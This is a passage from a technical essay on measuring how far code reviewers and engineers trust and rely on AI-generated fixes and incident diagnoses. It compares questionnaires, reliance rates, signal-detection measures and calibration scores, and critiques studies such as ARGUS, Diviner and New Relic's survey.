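Researchers also disagree about whether distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it is, because the more strongly people linked a word to trust, the less they linked it to distrust (a correlation of about −0.95). But that correlation is about what words mean, and doesn't show that a person who agrees with the trust statements about a particular tool will disagree with the distrust statements. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then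 rated their trust. Their answers didn't fit a single dimension, and a model with separate trust and distrust factors fit better. However, this separation may be due to wording, because negatively worded statements often cluster together whatever they are about.

The dispute matters because a combined score can make a reviewer with mixed views look like one with no opinion. A reviewer may be confident that a tool fixes most bugs but wary of the damage it occasionally does. If that reviewer agrees strongly with both the trust and the distrust statements, the answers largely cancel out and the score lands near the middle of the scale. Reporting trust and distrust separately avoids this.

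Scores from different studies are also hard to combine. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared Jian's scale with a newer one by Chancey and colleagues and found that the two scales measure different things, although both are said to measure trust. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated scale by altering parts of it.

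Even a perfect trust questionnaire produces a score that can't be compared directly with a tool's error rate. If a reviewer scores 5.2 out of 7 and the tool is wrong 5% of the time, researchers can't tell from those numbers whether 5.2 is too high. They can check whether scores rise when the tool improves, but reviewers whose scores track its reliability could still trust it too much throughout. Asking reviewers how many of the next 100 fixes will be correct solves this problem, because a team can compare an answer of 95 directly with the tool's record. Kohn and colleagues caution against treating such questions as a full measure of trust because the questions cover only the tool's competence, but competence is the relevant part for calibration to an error rate.

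A questionnaire also can't reliably predict how an individual reviewer will treat a pull request. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

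Reliance measures use the verdicts themselves. The simplest are two rates:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong fixes accepted}}{\text{all wrong fixes}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct fixes rejected}}{\text{all correct fixes}}.$$

The over-reliance rate is one minus the catch rate, and the under-reliance rate is the false-rejection rate. Reviewer A has an over-reliance rate of 40% and an under-reliance rate of 4.0%. Reviewer B does worse on both, with rates of 94% and 6.8%.

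Some studies combine the two rates into a single share of appropriate decisions, meaning correct advice followed plus wrong advice rejected. This share can be misleading when most of the advice is correct. Reviewer A gives the right verdict on 942 of the 1,000 fixes (94.2%) and B on 888 (88.8%), but someone who approved every fix unread would score higher than both, with 950 right (95%).

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how the combined share can rise without any improvement in judgement. Adding explanations to AI advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of the explanations did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations seem to have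 made people more willing to follow the AI, which raises the combined share when the AI is usually right.

Over- and under-reliance rates also don't show why a reviewer accepted a fix. Kohn and colleagues note that people may rely on automation because they are busy, even if they don't trust it much, and that they rely on it less when the risk is high.

Researchers sometimes record what people do before they decide. Kohn and colleagues list verification, such as double-checking the automation's advice, as a sign of distrust, and a quick decision as a sign of trust. A code-review system could record whether the reviewer opened each file or ran the program, and how long the review took. These records could help distinguish a reviewer who read a fix from one who approved it without reading it, but they don't show how well the reviewer understood the fix. The recorded time may also include breaks.

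### Recording a verdict before the advice

Someone who follows correct AI advice may have already known the answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that simple reliance rates can't distinguish these cases from good decisions to trust the AI. They therefore record a person's own answer, show the AI's advice, and then record a final answer. They exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agreed, and calculate two rates from the rest.

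Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the right answer}}{\text{person first wrong, AI right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{person first right, AI wrong}}.$$

Both rates would be 100% for someone who always switched when the AI was right and never when it was wrong.

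Schemmer and colleagues tried the method with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust score (of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

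The highlighting raised RAIR by about nine points (p = 0.05), while the trust score hardly changed. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour.

The two rates together suggest that the RSR of 71.9% mostly reflects people's reluctance to switch answers. Schemmer and colleagues interpret it instead as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. With only two possible answers, a person who disagrees with the AI either switches or doesn't, so an RSR of 71.9% means that people switched to the AI's wrong answer 28.1% of the time. They switched to its right answer almost as often, 29.6% of the time. With the highlighting, people switched 38.9% of the time when the AI was right and 30.5% when it was wrong, which suggests some ability to tell the difference.

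RAIR and RSR therefore need to be read together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR. The same pattern would appear if the examples had only made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer.

Recording a person's answer before showing them the AI's advice has become common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them did this. Ten used RAIR and RSR or the ideas behind them, ten used the simpler rates, and two used a method that also counts cases where the person and the AI first agree. Raees and Papangelis also summarise an earlier survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, which covered trust calibration research up to 2022 and distinguished the trust people report from the trust they demonstrate.

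RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated for A and B because ordinary review doesn't record a reviewer's first answer. The reviewer opens a pull request and sees a finished fix. A may have written some of the 912 correct fixes the same way without seeing them, and may have learned something from others.

Asking reviewers to write their own fix first would remove most of the benefit of having the tool. It would also be hard to tell whether the reviewer and the tool agreed. Agreement is easy to check when people label a hotel review as fake or genuine, but two correct fixes for one bug can look completely different. Raees and Papangelis say that generative AI often produces outputs with no single right answer, and that researchers have barely explored how to measure reliance on it. Twenty of their 22 studies used novices, so even the established measures have had little testing with experts.

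Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice might itself change the result, since they may defend a position once they have taken it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that offers some reassurance. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Their accuracy was not clearly different when they made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice than when they saw the advice at once.

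Partial substitutes are more practical for code. Reviewers can judge a fix before and after they see the tool's explanation or confidence score. This measures how much they rely on the explanation or score, not on the fix itself. Similarly, students in Papotti's experiment learned about the supposed security tool after they had made their choices. Another option, used in Eladawy's experiment, is a comparison group that gets no fix. This shows the average effect of a suggestion, but it can't identify which people were misled.

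### Sensitivity and willingness to reject

A reviewer can catch more wrong fixes by understanding the code better or just by rejecting more fixes. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that wrong fixes look more suspicious to the reviewer on average than correct ones, with some overlap, and that the reviewer rejects any fix above a certain level of suspicion.

In the standard version, suspicion follows a bell curve for each group, and both curves have the same spread. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. With $s$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false-rejection rate,

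$$d' = z(s) - z(f),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.975)$ is 1.96. A reviewer who can't tell wrong fixes from correct ones has a $d'$ of zero.

The decision criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to reject, measured from the midpoint between the two curves:

$$k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(s) + z(f)].$$

A positive $k$ means that the reviewer leans towards accepting.

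| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, $s$ | 60% | 6% |
| False-rejection rate, $f$ | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| $z(s)$ | 0.25 | −1.55 |
| $z(f)$ | −1.75 | −1.49 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Criterion, $k$ | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Both reviewers lean towards accepting, which is natural when 95% of the fixes are correct. The important difference is that B has no sensitivity.

Sensitivity is especially useful for comparing reviewers with different standards, such as Papotti's suspicious students and the more lenient Claude Opus 5.5. The students' $d'$ was about 0.3 if only "wrong" counts as a rejection, and about 0.5 if "partially correct" counts too. Opus at high effort had a $d'$ of about 1.7. The students and Opus reviewed different patches, but the comparison doesn't depend on how strict each reviewer was.

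A reviewer can have a high $d'$ and still set the criterion in the wrong place. Using the previous section's figures, accepting a wrong fix costs $2,000 and rejecting a correct one costs $100, so A's verdicts on the 1,000 fixes cost $43,800. With the same sensitivity, A's cheapest criterion would be almost exactly midway between the curves. A would then catch about 85% of the wrong fixes instead of 60%, but would also reject about 16% of the correct ones instead of 4%. The total cost would fall to about $31,000. If accepting a wrong fix cost only $200, A would already be rejecting too many fixes.

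The estimates are also less precise when the reviewer saw fewer wrong fixes. With 50 wrong fixes, a rough 95% interval for A's $d'$ runs from 1.6 to 2.4, and for B's from −0.6 to 0.5. With only ten, A's interval would be about twice as wide. If a reviewer caught all ten, the formula would give an infinite $d'$, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly before they calculate it.

Signal detection analysis can't distinguish a reviewer who misunderstands fixes from one who doesn't read them. Suppose a reviewer as good as A reads only half the fixes and approves the rest. Their catch rate falls to 30% and their false-rejection rate to 2%, which gives a $d'$ of 1.5. This makes them look worse than A at telling good fixes from bad, although they judge the fixes they read just as well.

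### Scoring stated probabilities

A yes-or-no verdict hides how sure the reviewer was. If reviewers instead state the probability that each fix is correct, their statements have the same unit as the tool's error rate. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the fix is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

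$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is simpler. It groups fixes with similar ratings, takes the gap between the average rating and the share of correct fixes in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert p_k - \bar{o}_k\rvert.$$

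Here $n_k$ is the number of fixes in group $k$, $p_k$ is their average rating and $\bar{o}_k$ is the share that are correct. Lin and colleagues reported the same kind of measure, an average gap, for language models' scores.

Suppose two new reviewers, C and D, rate the same 100 fixes, of which 80 are correct. C rates every fix 80%. D uses three ratings:

| D's rating | Fixes | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
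|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 48 | 96% | 4 points |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 points |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 20 points |

C's ECE is zero, because 80% of the fixes rated 80% are correct. D's is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 20 = 6$ points, so by this measure C is perfectly calibrated and D is overconfident. But C's ratings are useless for choosing which fixes to check, while a reviewer can use D's to single out 20 fixes, 12 of which are wrong.

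The Brier score gives D credit for this. C scores 0.160 and D scores 0.124. For grouped ratings like these, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the overall share of correct fixes.

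| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer C | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Reviewer D | 0.0088 | 0.0448 | 0.160 | 0.124 |

The uncertainty term depends only on the tool's error rate, so it is the same for both. D pays a small penalty for overconfidence and gains much more from separating good fixes from bad ones. (Resolution here is a statistical cousin of Lee and See's property of the same name.)

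ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the ratings. For example, a reviewer might give 50 fixes a 70% chance of being correct and another 50 a 90% chance, when 45 of the first 50 are correct and 35 of the second. The reviewer trusts the less reliable group more, and the ECE is 20 points if the researcher groups the fixes by rating. If the researcher puts all 100 fixes in one group, the average rating and the share correct are both 80%, so the ECE is zero.

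Reviewers A and B gave no probabilities. A researcher could count each approval as 100% and each rejection as 0%, which would make the Brier score equal to the share of mistaken verdicts. A would score 0.058 and B 0.112. But someone who rated every fix 95% without reading any would score better than both, at 0.0475. This method penalizes A for certainty that A never expressed, and it treats rejecting a correct fix as no less serious than merging a wrong one. The Brier score is a reasonable measure of whether stated probabilities are accurate, but a poor one of whether a reviewer's verdicts are useful. Using it also assumes that people can state their confidence sensibly, which the next section examines.

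### Separating misplaced reliance from poor discrimination

People working with an AI may do worse than they could because they follow it too often, too rarely, or on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up these problems. A team that does worse than the AI alone would have done better by following the AI every time, which suggests under-reliance. Yet researchers who examine the individual mistakes often find that people mainly accepted wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

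To separate the problems, Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then compare four payoffs:

- $R_0$ is the baseline, the better result of always following the AI and always following the person.
- $R$ is the benchmark, the best result that a perfectly rational decision-maker could expect with the available information.
- $R_m$ is the best result that a rational decision-maker could expect while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
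- $P$ is the person's actual result.

The gap between the benchmark and the actual result then splits into two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - P}{R - R_0}.$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Almost all the loss came from misjudging which advice to accept. Telling these people to be more sceptical would therefore have done little good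 unless it also helped them see which advice was wrong.

The method can also show that an experiment was badly chosen. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting the participants.

An adapted version works for reviewers A and B, where the alternative to following the tool is to reject the fix. At the costs used earlier, accepting all 1,000 fixes would cost $100,000 and rejecting them all would cost $95,000, so the baseline is to reject everything. Perfect verdicts would cost nothing. The best way to reject exactly 68 fixes is to reject all 50 wrong ones and 18 correct ones, which costs $1,800.

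| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of actual verdicts | $43,800 | $100,500 |
| Lowest possible cost with 68 rejections | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Reliance loss | 2% | 2% |
| Discrimination loss | 44% | 104% |

Both reviewers have the same reliance loss because they accept the same number of fixes. They differ only in discrimination. B's losses add up to more than 100% because B does worse than someone who rejects every fix.

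These figures depend heavily on what a rational reviewer could have known. The table assumes that perfect verdicts were possible. If the code instead gave no better evidence than A's sensitivity of 2.0 implies, the cheapest possible set of verdicts would cost about $31,000. No rational reviewer who rejected 68 fixes could then expect to do better than A did, so A's discrimination loss would be zero, and the reliance loss would be about 20%. Under this more realistic assumption, the advice to A changes from learning to read code better to rejecting more fixes.

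When every case is different, as with text or code, treating the recorded outcomes as fully predictable overstates what anyone could achieve. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and report that it supports the same conclusions. A similar analysis of code review would need many fixes with known outcomes and a sensible way to group them.

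### What the log leaves out

All the measures that separate reviewer A from reviewer B use the number of wrong fixes each reviewer rejected, which a team's log doesn't contain. Only merged fixes run in the real program, where a failure can show that a fix was wrong, so nobody learns how a rejected fix would have turned out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study also determines which outcomes become known.

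If every wrong fix that A merged eventually causes a visible failure, A's log shows 912 good merges, 20 bad ones and 68 rejections of unknown quality. If all 68 rejected fixes were correct, A caught none of the wrong ones, and the tool's error rate was 2.0%. If all 68 were wrong, A caught 77% of the wrong ones, and the error rate was 8.8%. B's log, with 47 bad merges, is consistent with a catch rate from 0% to 59%. Because these ranges overlap, the two logs taken separately don't show which reviewer is better.

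Comparing the two reviewers reveals more, because both saw the same fixes. B merged 47 wrong fixes, so at least 47 were wrong. A merged 20 wrong fixes and rejected only 68 fixes in total, so at most 88 were wrong. A's catch rate is therefore between 57% and 77%, and B's is between 0% and 47%. Few teams have two people review every fix, but assigning fixes to reviewers at random would allow a similar, less exact comparison. The comparison wouldn't work if the senior reviewer always got the hard fixes.

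In practice the log is worse than this, because some failures have yet to appear. If only half of A's bad merges have been discovered, the log shows ten. A reviewer who misses subtle errors will also look better in the log than one who misses obvious ones.

Missing outcomes distort calibration scores too. Suppose reviewer D rates 100 fixes and merges only the 80 rated 80% or higher. The other 20, rated 60%, never run, so the log has no outcomes for the fixes where D was most overconfident. D's ECE is 2.5 points on the merged fixes, compared with 6 points on all 100, so D seems better calibrated than they are.

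A and B each rejected only 68 fixes, so a second expert could check all of them. For A, the expert would find that 30 of the rejected fixes were incorrect and 38 were correct. Accepted fixes take more work to check, because a random sample of 100 of A's 932 merges would contain only about two incorrect ones. The expert should not know the first reviewer's verdict, and should record separately whether a fix is incorrect or merely unwelcome, since METR's maintainers rejected many patches for reasons such as style. With seeded faults, the team does not have to wait for outcomes, because it already knows those fixes are wrong when the reviewer sees them.

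## What reviewers' confidence ratings show

A team can ask reviewers how confident they are in a fix even if it doesn't know how its rejected fixes would have turned out. METR, for instance, collected confidence ratings from 1 to 10. Reviewers can give a rating in seconds, while finding out whether a fix is correct can take much longer. Calculating a Brier score or calibration error involves treating the rating as the probability that the fix is correct. But reviewers may mean something else by it, and even an honest estimate of correctness can rise for reasons unrelated to the code.

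### Three questions behind one number

Suppose a form asks, "How confident are you in this fix, from 1 to 10?" A reviewer could take this as a question about the fix (is it correct?), about their own judgement (am I sure of my verdict?) or about the tool (would I let it make changes like this without me?). A sensible reviewer might give very different answers:

| Fix | Is it correct? | Am I sure of my verdict? | Would I let the tool act alone? |
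|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the indentation of a file | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deletes the search page to clear an SQL injection alert | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Adds a lock in code the reviewer doesn't know | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Changes one line of the login check | 9 | 9 | 2 |

A reviewer who is certain that a fix is wrong to delete the search page could honestly rate their confidence as 1, if they mean confidence in the fix, or 10, if they mean confidence in their own judgment. If one reviewer gives the fix a 1 and another gives it a 10, they may agree completely, but their average of 5.5 makes them look unsure. A high rating for correctness also doesn't mean that a reviewer would let the tool merge its next fix unread. They might give a login fix a 9 because it is probably correct, but still want to read the next one because a mistake there could expose every account.

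Each meaning of "confidence" also needs a different check. A team can compare ratings of a fix's correctness with how the fix turns out. It has to compare reviewers' certainty in their verdicts with whether those verdicts were right, because a reviewer who confidently rejects a bad fix has done well. Willingness to let the tool act alone depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, so a team can't tell whether that rating was right by testing the fix.

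Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, found that on-call engineers, who respond to outages, trusted a tool's diagnosis much more than its suggested fixes. ARGUS investigates failures in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers, and posts a diagnosis with recommended fixes in the team's chat channel. Six engineers at one company looked at its reports. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". None proposed giving ARGUS full autonomy. The sample is tiny, and the engineers may have been polite to the people who built the tool. Still, a single rating from any of them would have combined trust in the diagnosis with doubt about the fixes.

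The engineers also disagreed about the confidence label on each report. Two found it useful, while three ignored it or considered it harmful. ARGUS calculates the label from the share of its data requests that succeeded and the number of other sources it found, such as notes on similar incidents. Senja and colleagues explain that the engineers who dismissed the label wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right, but the label measures the quality of the evidence.

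Under the published rule, seven of ARGUS's ten test reports earn the label "Very High" and three earn "High". All three "High" reports had a fully correct diagnosis and usable fixes. Of the seven "Very High" reports, two had a diagnosis that was only partly correct, and three recommended fixes that were vague, incomplete or wrong. Ten reports are too few to show that the higher label usually goes with worse reports, but they show that the label isn't a probability of being right.

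Engineers may also want to check a conclusion they already trust before acting on it. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a tool that diagnoses outages from system logs. Engineers hesitated to act on its summaries during serious outages, so each report lists the figures behind every hint. For example, one server address appeared in 15.3% of error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests. Engineers said that being able to verify the hints before acting was key to using the tool, even when they trusted its overall conclusion.

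### Longer explanations and higher ratings

People can become more confident in an AI's answer without getting any better at judging it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed this in two experiments with 301 people recruited online. Each person saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In one experiment, 122 people saw the models' normal explanations. In the other, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

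Longer explanations made participants more confident in answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference that could easily be chance.

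With the models' normal explanations, participants had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. The explanations therefore left out useful information the models had about which answers were doubtful. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't clearly better at judging the answers.

These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to code review. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, the questions were multiple-choice or trivia, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old. A code reviewer can run the program instead of relying on the explanation. In Alarcon's experiment with code repairs, comments had no significant effect on trust, though those comments were short. Explanation length seems most likely to have an effect when a reviewer has little time and the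 explanation is easier to read than the code. A team could test this by randomly giving reviewers a short or a long explanation of the same fix.

### Missing feedback and different scales

Reviewers may never learn how accurate their confidence ratings were, because a wrong fix can take months to cause a failure and many companies don't track defects found after release.

One engineer who tried ARGUS described a flaw in a report that a reviewer could have learned about only later. ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because the system couldn't download a software image. A clean-up policy had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to the service where that policy was set. Nothing in the report showed that it had missed the underlying cause, so an engineer who rated it when it arrived could reasonably have given it a high score.

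Even reviewers who know what their ratings mean may use the scale differently. Suppose a generous reviewer gives correct fixes a 10 and wrong ones an 8, while a strict reviewer gives correct fixes a 6 and wrong ones a 4. Both reviewers separate correct fixes from wrong ones perfectly. But if the team rechecks everything rated below 7, it will recheck every fix the strict reviewer rated, including the correct ones, and miss all the wrong fixes the generous reviewer rated. Ranking each reviewer's fixes separately would solve the problem, provided both reviewers get a similar mix of correct and wrong fixes.

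Steyvers and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings for each of the nine types of explanation, then correlated these averages between pairs of participants. The mean correlation was between 0.34 and 0.55, depending on the experiment, so participants agreed only moderately about which explanations deserved more confidence. The correlations don't capture differences like the one between the generous and strict reviewers, because a correlation doesn't change when one person rates everything four points higher.

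### Who answers, and whether they are right

Ratings can also mislead when only some people give them. Slides from a talk at SREcon25 EMEA, a USENIX conference for engineers who keep online services running, set a target "helpful rate" of at least 70% for an AI agent that helps during outages. Suppose that rate came from voluntary votes, and an agent gave 1,000 answers, half of them helpful. If engineers voted on 30% of the helpful answers and 10% of the unhelpful ones, there would be 150 positive votes and 50 negative ones. The helpful rate would be 75%, which is above the target.

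Raters can agree and still be wrong, because people with similar backgrounds can miss the same things. In the ARGUS study, two raters independently scored the ten reports on correctness, supporting evidence and usable recommendations. They agreed on 25 of the 30 scores. A practising on-call engineer then lowered some of the scores they had agreed on (four according to the paper's text, five according to its table). For example, both raters had given full marks to recommendations that included a command for finding a software image in Amazon's registry, although the image was on Docker Hub.

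The raters' agreement on 25 of 30 scores (83%) is also not far above chance. They gave full marks about 85% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree on roughly 74% of scores. Senja and colleagues report two measures of agreement that correct for chance, with values of 0.36 and 0.81. They prefer the higher one because it works better when nearly all the scores are the same. Neither measure can detect a mistake that both raters made.

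### What an average leaves out

Even if every reviewer understands the question and answers it, the average rating doesn't show whether they can tell right fixes from wrong ones. Suppose three reviewers rate the same 100 fixes, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong:

| | Average for correct fixes | Average for wrong fixes | Overall average | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer E | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
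| Reviewer F | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Reviewer G | 7.5 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

(Reviewer E rates every fix 8, and an AUC calculation usually counts a tie as half. Reviewer F gives only 9s and 4s. Reviewer G gives half the correct fixes a 7, the other half an 8, and every wrong fix a 10.)

Reviewers E, F and G all have an average confidence rating of 8 out of 10. F's ratings identify every wrong fix, while E's identify none. G is most confident in the wrong fixes, perhaps because they are long and polished. As with acceptance rates, telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which fixes are correct.

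Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't solve this, and it adds less certainty than a team might expect from the number of ratings. Suppose five reviewers each rate 100 fixes, and their averages are 9, 9, 8, 7 and 7, so the overall average is again 8. If each reviewer's own ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, treating all 500 ratings as independent gives a 95% interval of about 7.8 to 8.2. But a team that wants to know how reviewers in general would rate the tool has a sample of only five reviewers, and the interval based on their five averages is about 6.8 to 9.2.

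Statisticians often express this as an effective sample size. With $n$ ratings in total and $m$ from each reviewer, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between reviewers. In this example $\rho$ is about 0.30, so the 500 ratings are worth about 16 independent ones. Ten reviewers with 50 ratings each would be worth about 32. If the reviewers all rate the same fixes, the ratings are less informative still about fixes in general.

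Steyvers and colleagues largely avoided this mistake. Their 301 participants gave about 12,000 ratings, but the researchers calculated an AUC for each person and based their error margins on the differences between people.

### Microsoft's incident study

*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study, illustrates several of these problems. The researchers trained GPT-3-era models on descriptions of past outages to suggest causes and mitigations (steps that restore the service, such as undoing a recent change). They contacted the owners of 50 recent incidents, and 25 responded.

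Incident owners reviewed five suggestions from each of four OpenAI models, picked the best one or none, and rated the correctness of their pick from 1 to 5. The best model averaged 3.16 for mitigations. When Ahmed and colleagues took the highest score any of the four models received for each incident, the average rose to 4.04.

That 4.04 is weak evidence of how the models would perform in an outage. The owners had already resolved the incidents, so they could recognise the best suggestion. An engineer during an outage would have to choose among 20 suggestions without knowing the answer. Rating only the best of many suggestions also makes a weak tool look good. If each suggestion had an independent 10% chance of being right, at least one of five would be right 41% of the time, and at least one of 20 would be right 88% of the time. The models' suggestions were probably often similar, so the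 real effect would be smaller.

The owners also rated readability, and their knowledge did help them separate it from correctness. They gave the causes suggested by RoBERTa, an older language model, a median of 5 for readability and 1 for correctness. RoBERTa produced only 160 different causes for 2,621 incidents, so many were generic. A code reviewer who doesn't already know the answer may find it harder to rate a fix's correctness without being influenced by how polished it looks.

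Ahmed and colleagues also asked the owners how useful language models were for resolving incidents. More than 70% gave a score of 3 or higher, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and only 11 of the 27 scores in the published table were 4 or 5. (The table has two more scores than there were respondents.) Half of the owners didn't respond. If they had given the best mitigations an average score of 2, the overall average for those mitigations would have been about 3.0 instead of 4.04.

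The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistically significant results, but they call the models' performance a stepping stone toward automation. The ratings support the more modest step of showing suggestions to engineers who are free to ignore them. Even then, one owner worried that a wrong suggestion would prolong the investigation. The incidents were already over, so nobody could test whether the suggested mitigations would have worked.

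### New Relic's survey

Technology leaders can rate AI-written code highly and still see more production incidents. For New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), Hanover Research surveyed 200 technology leaders in the United States. Of these, 94% rated AI-generated code higher in quality than human-written code, which New Relic describes as a judgement made at code review. Over the previous year, 78% had seen an increase in production incidents, and 86% said senior staff were spending more time fixing code. At least 72% of respondents must therefore have both rated AI code higher and seen more incidents.

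New Relic explains the contrast by arguing that reviewers see how clean the code looks but not how it behaves in production. This is plausible and fits the finding that many developers think AI code can look correct without being reliable. But the survey can't show that the highly rated code caused the additional incidents, because nobody matched the rating of a particular change with what happened to that change.

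The number of incidents can also rise even as code improves. If a company ships twice as many changes and each one is 25% less likely to fail, it will have 50% more incidents. Most respondents said that AI produced or heavily revised more than half of their weekly code, and New Relic reports that features were shipping faster. A fair test would compare failures per change for AI-written and human-written code of similar difficulty.

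New Relic says that AI code introduces about 1.7 times as many critical runtime problems, but it links that figure to a report by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* incorrectly presents the figure as a result of New Relic's own survey.

The respondents were also all managers or above with a say in buying software, so their ratings may reflect what their teams told them more than their own reading of code. New Relic sells tools for monitoring software in production, and its main conclusion is that companies need such tools. The survey is still a useful warning against treating high ratings as proof of reliability. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their teams often or always trusted AI code enough to ship it without checking every line.

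### Newer tests of incident-response agents

Several evaluations from 2026 rely less on opinion. *SREGym* (2026) creates failures in a running system and runs a check designed for each failure to see whether the agent repaired it. A language model judges diagnoses by filling in a checklist, and a domain expert independently labelled 100 results to test the model's verdicts. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) calculates all its scores from records of what happened in the system.

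Real outages are harder to score because nobody knows the correct answer beforehand. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that investigates outages at Meta and leaves the repair to people. They compared its findings with the causes that responders later established. The agent found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. A language model did the scoring, and two experts scored a sample without seeing the model's scores. People's ratings still matter here, but the experts answer narrow questions about cases whose outcome is known.

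Diviner's results also show why a well-supported report may deserve less confidence than it inspires. Ghosh and colleagues separately scored how well the evidence supported each investigation's claims. For memory leaks and similar problems, this score averaged 66%, but Diviner found the exact cause only 30% of the time. A reviewer who checked the cited evidence could easily come away too confident in the diagnosis. (The overall average for supporting evidence, 80%, is hard to reconcile with the published averages for individual types of incident, which range from 61% to 80%.)

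Ghosh and colleagues excluded investigations without enough reviewed evidence from the 45% figure, and Diviner may do better or worse on those. The figure is still much better evidence than a satisfaction score, because an engineer who likes a wrong diagnosis can't raise it.

### When ratings are useful

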